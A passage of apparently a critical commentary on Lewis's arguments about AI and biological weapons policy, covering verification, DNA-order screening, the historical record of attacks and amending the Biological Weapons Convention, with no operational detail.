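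Verification is difficult too, because the same equipment can make weapons, beer or medicine. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after misreading evidence that seemed to link it to such weapons. Screening is much easier to verify than a promise not to design weapons with AI, because an inspector can place a test order with a DNA company and see whether it asks questions, while a secret weapons programme is hard to find.

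Lewis thinks that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He writes that nobody has used one except "in a salad bar and a subway car", but this is wrong. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States infected 22 people and killed five, as Hindustan Times recounts, and the Tokyo subway attack used a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon. The risk of infecting its own side may deter a government, but it is less likely to deter a group that welcomes mass death. Lewis is more convincing when he says that spreading an agent is difficult, although a contagious one would keep spreading after its release.

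Finally, he would rather amend existing agreements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, than write a new one for AI. That is sensible for a ban on weapons, but a DNA supplier in Boston or Munich would still have no duty to check a private customer's order until Congress or the EU passed a law.
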